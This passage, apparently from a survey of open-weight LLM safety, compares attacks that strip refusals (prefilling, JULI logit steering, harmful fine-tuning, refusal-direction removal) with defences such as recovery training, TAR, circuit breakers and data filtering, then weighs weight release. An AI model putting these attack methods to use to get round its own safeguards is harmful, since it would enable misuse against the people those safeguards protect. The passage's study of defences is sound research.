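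With this limit, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Performance on three ordinary tasks stayed within about four points of normal fine-tuning. Applying the strong limit to every token was even safer, but the model then learned almost nothing from a set of mathematics problems, scoring 2.1% instead of 41.7%.

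An attacker with the weights can leave out all of these methods. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) states more generally that no outside control can restrict what goes into or comes out of an open-weight model. Even on a company's own servers, SafeDecoding might fail if customers could prefill replies, because the prefill would already have supplied the two tokens it protects. The tests described here used prompt attacks and harmful requests, so they don't show whether this would happen.

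### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Prefilling works because shallow alignment makes a model unlikely to start a harmful answer but does little to keep it from continuing one. A deeper defence must also make the model likely to stop and refuse partway through.

Qi and colleagues trained a model to do this with *safety recovery examples*. Each one starts with a harmful request $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, written $h_{\le k}$, then switches abruptly to a refusal $r$. The researchers built 256 of these examples. Half of the time they used no harmful tokens at all, and otherwise they chose $k$ at random between 1 and 100. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to repeat its own earlier answers $y'$ to ordinary instructions $x'$. The full objective is to minimise

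$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared the new version with the original. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Attack | Original | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Many sampling settings, keeping the worst reply | 54.9% | 11.3% |
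| The same, on a second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning the model to see itself as fully obedient | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |

The defence made prefilling attacks much less successful, and the number of prefilled tokens hardly mattered, at least within the range covered in training. It also made sampling attacks much weaker, as one would expect if an opening that happens to comply no longer leads to a harmful answer. The model's usefulness changed little, since its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Deliberate fine-tuning still broke the defence more than half of the time. It was much better at preventing accidental damage, such as when a model stops refusing harmful requests after training on conversation summaries.

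#### A later attack on the same model

Wang and colleagues attacked this deepened model with JULI, which uses a small network to adjust the probability of every token. The scores below are for AdvBench.

| Attack | Original Llama 2: harm / information | Deepened model: harm / information |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled agreement | 2.51 / 1.74 | 1.01 / 0.00 |
| JULI | 4.22 / 3.50 | 4.72 / 3.98 |

Recovery training completely stopped the attack that prefills a short phrase, but gave no protection against JULI. JULI scored slightly higher on the deepened model than on the original, but slightly lower on a second set of requests, so the increase probably means little.

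The difference makes sense if recovery works by giving the model repeated chances to refuse. Suppose that after a harmful opening the model has a 20% chance of switching to a refusal at each token. An attacker who controls only the opening then gets 20 more harmful tokens about 1% of the time. If the attacker can also adjust every later prediction and cut that 20% to 0.1%, the harmful reply continues for 20 tokens about 98% of the time. Even if training raises the chance of recovery at every position, someone who controls the logits can lower it again.

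Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's activations when a reply turns harmful, did somewhat better against the same attack. On Llama-3-8B they lowered JULI's harm score from 4.57 to 3.08, or from 3.12 to 1.92 when the attack could use only the five most likely tokens. The score for LINT, an attack that regenerates parts of the reply, fell from 3.77 to 1.95. Raising a token's probability helps an attacker less if the defence has also damaged the model's underlying predictions. But recovery training was tested on a different model, so the results don't show that circuit breakers are better.

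#### Committing to a decision first

Ma and colleagues' model, which writes down a decision before replying, has a similar limit. They trained it against harmful requests spread over several conversation turns, and Llama-3.1-8B's average share of safe replies rose from 60% to over 90%. It also refused 20% to 22% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 10%.

They then tested 104 direct harmful requests, sampling 12 replies to each under varied settings. The trained models almost never switched from deciding to refuse to deciding to comply. Prefilling was harder to resist. After a forced refusal, the researchers inserted the start of a real harmful answer and let the model continue. Training gave the Llama model considerable protection when the inserted text was short, but less as the text grew, and Qwen3-8B had little protection even against short text. Ma and colleagues say the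 defence fails against an attacker who can write freely into the reply. They designed it for attackers who control only the user's side of the conversation.

Zhang, Lu and Li train a model to write harmless code when grammar constraints prevent it from refusing in words. This also gives the model a safe way to continue in a situation its earlier training didn't cover. Each of these methods depends on the developer anticipating the situation.

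### Can training make a safeguard hard to remove?

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to protect models against fine-tuning by simulating it during training. Their method, TAR, begins with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusal training or the suppression of knowledge about weapons. It then repeats three steps:

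1. Fine-tune copies of the model as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard each copy has lost.
3. Change the original weights so that the same attacks would remove less of it, while preserving the model's other abilities.

If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{safeguard}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{abilities}}(\theta)$$

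where a higher $L_{\text{safeguard}}$ means that the attack removed more of the safeguard. Doing the third step exactly would require working out how every update in the simulated attack depended on the starting weights. TAR takes a shortcut and treats the attack as adding a fixed change to $\theta$. It can then measure a gradient on the attacked copy and use it directly on the original.

The choice of $L_{\text{safeguard}}$ was important. In tests on knowledge about weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues had more success rewarding the defender for high entropy than for high prediction error in the attacked model. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its predictions evenly over the vocabulary. Rewarding high entropy eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run. When they rewarded high error instead, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack, then fell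 as the attack recovered. For refusal, they used a preference loss.

They tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which TAR had not seen in training. They report that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps, whereas ordinary refusal training breaks down after a handful. This was an advance on a problem some researchers had considered intractable. But the claim covers only attackers who fine-tune for about 500 steps and don't use a large share of the compute originally used to train the model. The researchers explicitly left out jailbreak prompts.

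Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences against harmful fine-tuning assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. A pretrained model already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to elicit it. Using simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning, they raised attack success rates on safeguarded open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test.

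Attackers can also get around defences against fine-tuning by editing the weights directly. Young cites a test on Llama-3.1-8B in which the attacker could choose the best of 96 edits, each removing the refusal direction at a single layer. The attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models with these defences, and 99% of the time without a defence. Protection against fine-tuning therefore seems to carry over poorly to direct edits.

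### Defences against removing the refusal direction

Removing the refusal direction takes little work because the direction is easy to find and so much of refusal depends on it. A developer can try to make the direction harder to find or make refusal less dependent on it.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) takes the second approach by changing how models express refusal. It fine-tunes three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. According to Young, removing the refusal direction then lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. This fits Labunets's finding that more varied refusal openings made a single direction less important.

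Developers can also remove the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Young cites two such methods. One cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. The other, which removes the direction at random moments to teach the model to rebuild its refusal afterwards, cut attack success by about 95%.

An alternative defence is to hide the refusal direction. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write random substitutes, or aliases, for the usual refusal signal. A matching edit to the matrices that read from the stream keeps the model's behaviour nearly the same. An attacker who averages activations should then find it harder to recover a useful direction. On Llama-3-8B the benefit was small, with a refusal score after an attack 2.16 points higher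 than without the defence. On Gemma-2-9B the score was 14.70 points higher, but the model lost more general ability and its rate of harmful output stayed about the same, so the extra refusals were of limited value. A related defence that plants false directions did better in a test that Young cites, cutting attack success on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%.

These defences mostly target one way of finding the direction, and attackers have others. Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search doesn't average activations, and the optimised edit Young tested doesn't use a direction. Young notes that defences built around estimating the direction may lose their value as attackers stop relying on it.

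*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals, and proposes deceiving them instead. Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a defence can still change what the model says after its refusals are gone. Young describes a defence of this kind that makes most answers to hazardous requests false. An attacker who can't tell a correct procedure from a wrong one might be worse off than if the model had refused. But the model might also mislead someone with a legitimate question, such as a doctor asking about a poison. Attackers who know about the defence could also try to remove it, for example by training the model on correct answers.

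Some test results may also depend on whether the model's reasoning mode was on. *Fool's Gold* observes that evaluations of tampering rarely report this setting, although it measurably changes how well attacks work and an attacker with the weights can choose it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Every attack on decoding reweights predictions that the model already makes. If the model never learned a dangerous fact, the correct continuation is no more likely than plausible wrong ones, and making the model more willing to answer won't supply the missing fact. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and for each step the model gives equal probability to four options, one of them correct. An attacker who removes every refusal will still get a fully correct version only about once in a million replies, and would need to know the procedure already to recognise it.

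*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that developers can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models by filtering the pretraining data. Filtering keeps unwanted knowledge from entering the model, while *unlearning* tries to remove it after training. Unlearning can leave much of the knowledge in place, as Schwinn and colleagues showed with the Harry Potter books. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise say that existing unlearning methods fail against attackers who have the weights.

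An attacker can get around filtering by fine-tuning the model on the missing material, though they have to find it first, and the effort rises with the amount they need. They can also paste a document into the prompt and ask the model to explain or apply it. A capable model might use general science, which nobody would want to filter out, to work out some of what was removed. Many harms don't require rare knowledge anyway. A model that writes well can write a fraudulent email or a threatening letter, and no developer could remove that ability and still have a useful model.

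Filtering is therefore most promising for a few areas, such as biological and chemical weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and fairly separate from other knowledge. The developer also has to choose it before training, because protecting an existing model this way requires training it again from the beginning.

### Should developers release the weights?

If refusal won't survive release, a developer needs to know what the model can do without it. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were testing this thoroughly. Meta, for example, generally didn't publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

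OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the next month, describes such a test, and a separate OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), is devoted to the approach. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI acted as an attacker and fine-tuned versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity. It kept these versions private and used them to answer two questions.

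The first question was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. An internal advisory group concluded from the results that the model didn't reach the threshold in either area, even when trained with OpenAI's advanced methods. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well.

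This is more useful evidence than a refusal rate. Struppek and colleagues later got gpt-oss-120b to answer nearly all of their harmful requests, so its refusals can't justify releasing it. The case for release depends on the claim that even a fully cooperative version wouldn't be dangerous enough to withhold, and an attacker who removes the refusals doesn't disprove that claim.

The test still has limits. OpenAI probably had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so the result is more reassuring for the period just after release. But the weights will remain available as training methods improve and attackers get better data and tools to use with them. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and had its own group review them.

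The two questions can also give different answers over time. Comparing a release with other open models measures the extra risk it adds, and a developer can reasonably say that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent. But if every developer uses this argument, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can bring open models to a level that nobody would have accepted in one step. A fixed threshold like the one in OpenAI's first question avoids this problem, provided that the developer doesn't raise it when a model gets close.

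The strongest reason to restrict the release of a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model, remove a setting or close a customer's account, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* says there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. Tamirisa and colleagues add that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company that releases a model which criminals can easily adapt might be liable for the results.

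Tamirisa and colleagues also give two of the main arguments for open weights, that they lower costs for users and let academics study safety and security. Research on these attacks shows the second benefit. Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to find the refusal direction, and Qi and colleagues needed them to show that safety training was shallow and to build a deeper version. Outsiders can't do that work through an interface that returns only text, and Casper and colleagues argue that even rigorous audits need more access than that. Companies could partly meet this need by giving selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them, but they would then choose who looks for flaws in their own models.
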